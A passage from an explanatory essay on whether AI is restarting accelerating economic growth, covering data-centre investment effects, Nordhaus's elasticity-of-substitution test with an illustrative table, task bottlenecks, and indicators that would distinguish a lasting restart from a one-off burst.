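Part of the recent growth comes from building data centres for AI. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that this construction has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports, such as chips, which count towards the output of the countries that make them. Adding the extra spending from the rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

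An investment boom can raise growth only while investment is rising. If spending on domestically produced data centres goes from 1% of GDP to 3% over two years, it adds about one percentage point to growth in each of those years. If spending then stays at 3%, it adds nothing further, and if it falls back to 1%, it subtracts what it had added. To keep adding a point a year, spending would have to take up an ever larger share of the economy. Building data centres can raise the long-run growth rate only through what people do with them once they are finished.

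These figures are still only weak evidence against a restart. Electricity and computers each took decades to raise productivity much. Axios allows for a similar delay with AI, because companies have to redesign how they work and workers have to learn when to trust the systems. If AI research began to accelerate only in late 2025, a clear effect on national productivity a year later would be very surprising.

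### Nordhaus's condition

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus asked under what conditions computers would make economic growth keep accelerating. His answer depends on how easily firms can replace other inputs with computing, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that if computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to other inputs, firms use about 2% more of it relative to those inputs.

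The next table uses invented figures to show the difference this makes. In it, computing starts by earning half of all income, which is far too much for a real economy but keeps the arithmetic simple. The amount of everything else stays the same, and output starts at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the computing | Output with 10,000 times | Computing's final share of income |
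|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | just under 2 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | 99% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, computing becomes almost free, but adding more of it barely raises output. Output can never more than double, because everything that computers can't replace holds it back. At an elasticity of 2, output comes to depend almost entirely on computing. Firms invest part of their output in more computing at falling prices, so both the stock of computing and output grow by a larger percentage each year. Growth keeps accelerating only if the elasticity is above 1, and even then output need not become infinite at a finite date.

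By taking square roots, Cotra assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between researchers and experiments (the middle row). If the true elasticity is lower, her ten-fold increase in labour would not have been enough, and progress in AI would be closer to its ceiling than she thinks.

The first row also covers the simplest kind of bottleneck. For example, a project might need 100 hours of work, half of which AI can speed up. If AI does its half ten times as fast, the project takes 55 hours and is finished about 1.8 times as fast as before. If AI does its half a thousand times as fast, the project still takes slightly more than 50 hours, because the other half takes as long as before, so the whole project can be at most twice as fast however good the AI becomes.

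An economy with such a limit could still grow unusually fast for a couple of decades before the extra growth stopped. Doubling output over twenty years adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. Added to ordinary growth of about 2%, that makes about 5.5% a year, and people living through it might reasonably conclude that the acceleration had returned.

For growth to continue, AI has to take over some of the work that is left. If the share of tasks it can speed up rises from half to three-quarters, the ceiling rises from two times to four. Each time the remaining work halves, the ceiling doubles. If every halving takes equally long, the ceiling grows exponentially. It grows like a hyperbola only if each halving comes sooner than the last. The remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, so the halvings will probably slow down. But machines that can do research might also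 find ways to automate those tasks.

Nordhaus did not know the elasticity for the whole economy, so he looked for its consequences. If an economy is approaching a singularity, productivity growth should be rising, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital, and computing should make up a growing share of that capital. He also checked whether consumers spent a larger share of their money on information goods as these got cheaper. Most of his tests came out against a singularity. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital were rising, as his model requires, but so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels he was looking for. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

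Nordhaus's data came from before the present AI boom, and nobody seems to have repeated the full set of tests since. New figures allow a rough check of two of them. Productivity growth is 2.1% and not rising, so it still fails. Capital's share of income does better. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Nordhaus's model predicts such a fall, but labour's share had been falling slowly for decades before AI could have had much effect on it.

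### How to tell a restart from a burst

The AI laboratories will probably provide an answer first. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the old rate, then 2025 brought a single step up to a faster pace, like the one Epoch AI found when reasoning models appeared. If the factor rises to four and then to eight while computing power grows no faster than before, the feedback that Good described is at work. The AI Futures Project's forecast allows a sharper test. If AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027 and progress does not speed up much further, the most likely reason would be a shortage of computing power for experiments, since people would no longer be the bottleneck.

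Where the gains appear also matters. If METR's staff want to use some of the next set of AI-designed tests, or if the length of tasks AI can do in ordinary office work begins to double as fast as on the chart, that would suggest AI is starting to speed up the half of the work that had seemed impossible to accelerate. Proofs of more famous theorems would be much weaker evidence, since mathematics was always the easiest field for AI to make fast progress in.

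If output per hour keeps growing quickly after companies stop adding data centres, the growth comes from people using AI rather than from the construction. For acceleration to have restarted worldwide, output would have to double in less than the 15 years it took between 1960 and 1975, when it grew 4.7% a year. A ten-year doubling, which Christiano expected to come first if the old trend resumed, requires growth of about 7% a year.

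American output per hour would have to grow by more than 2.8% a year, measured between similar points in the business cycle, to exceed its average growth rate for 1920–1970. Proving that the acceleration had restarted would take a fast decade followed by a faster one, not just a single fast decade like that of the computer boom.
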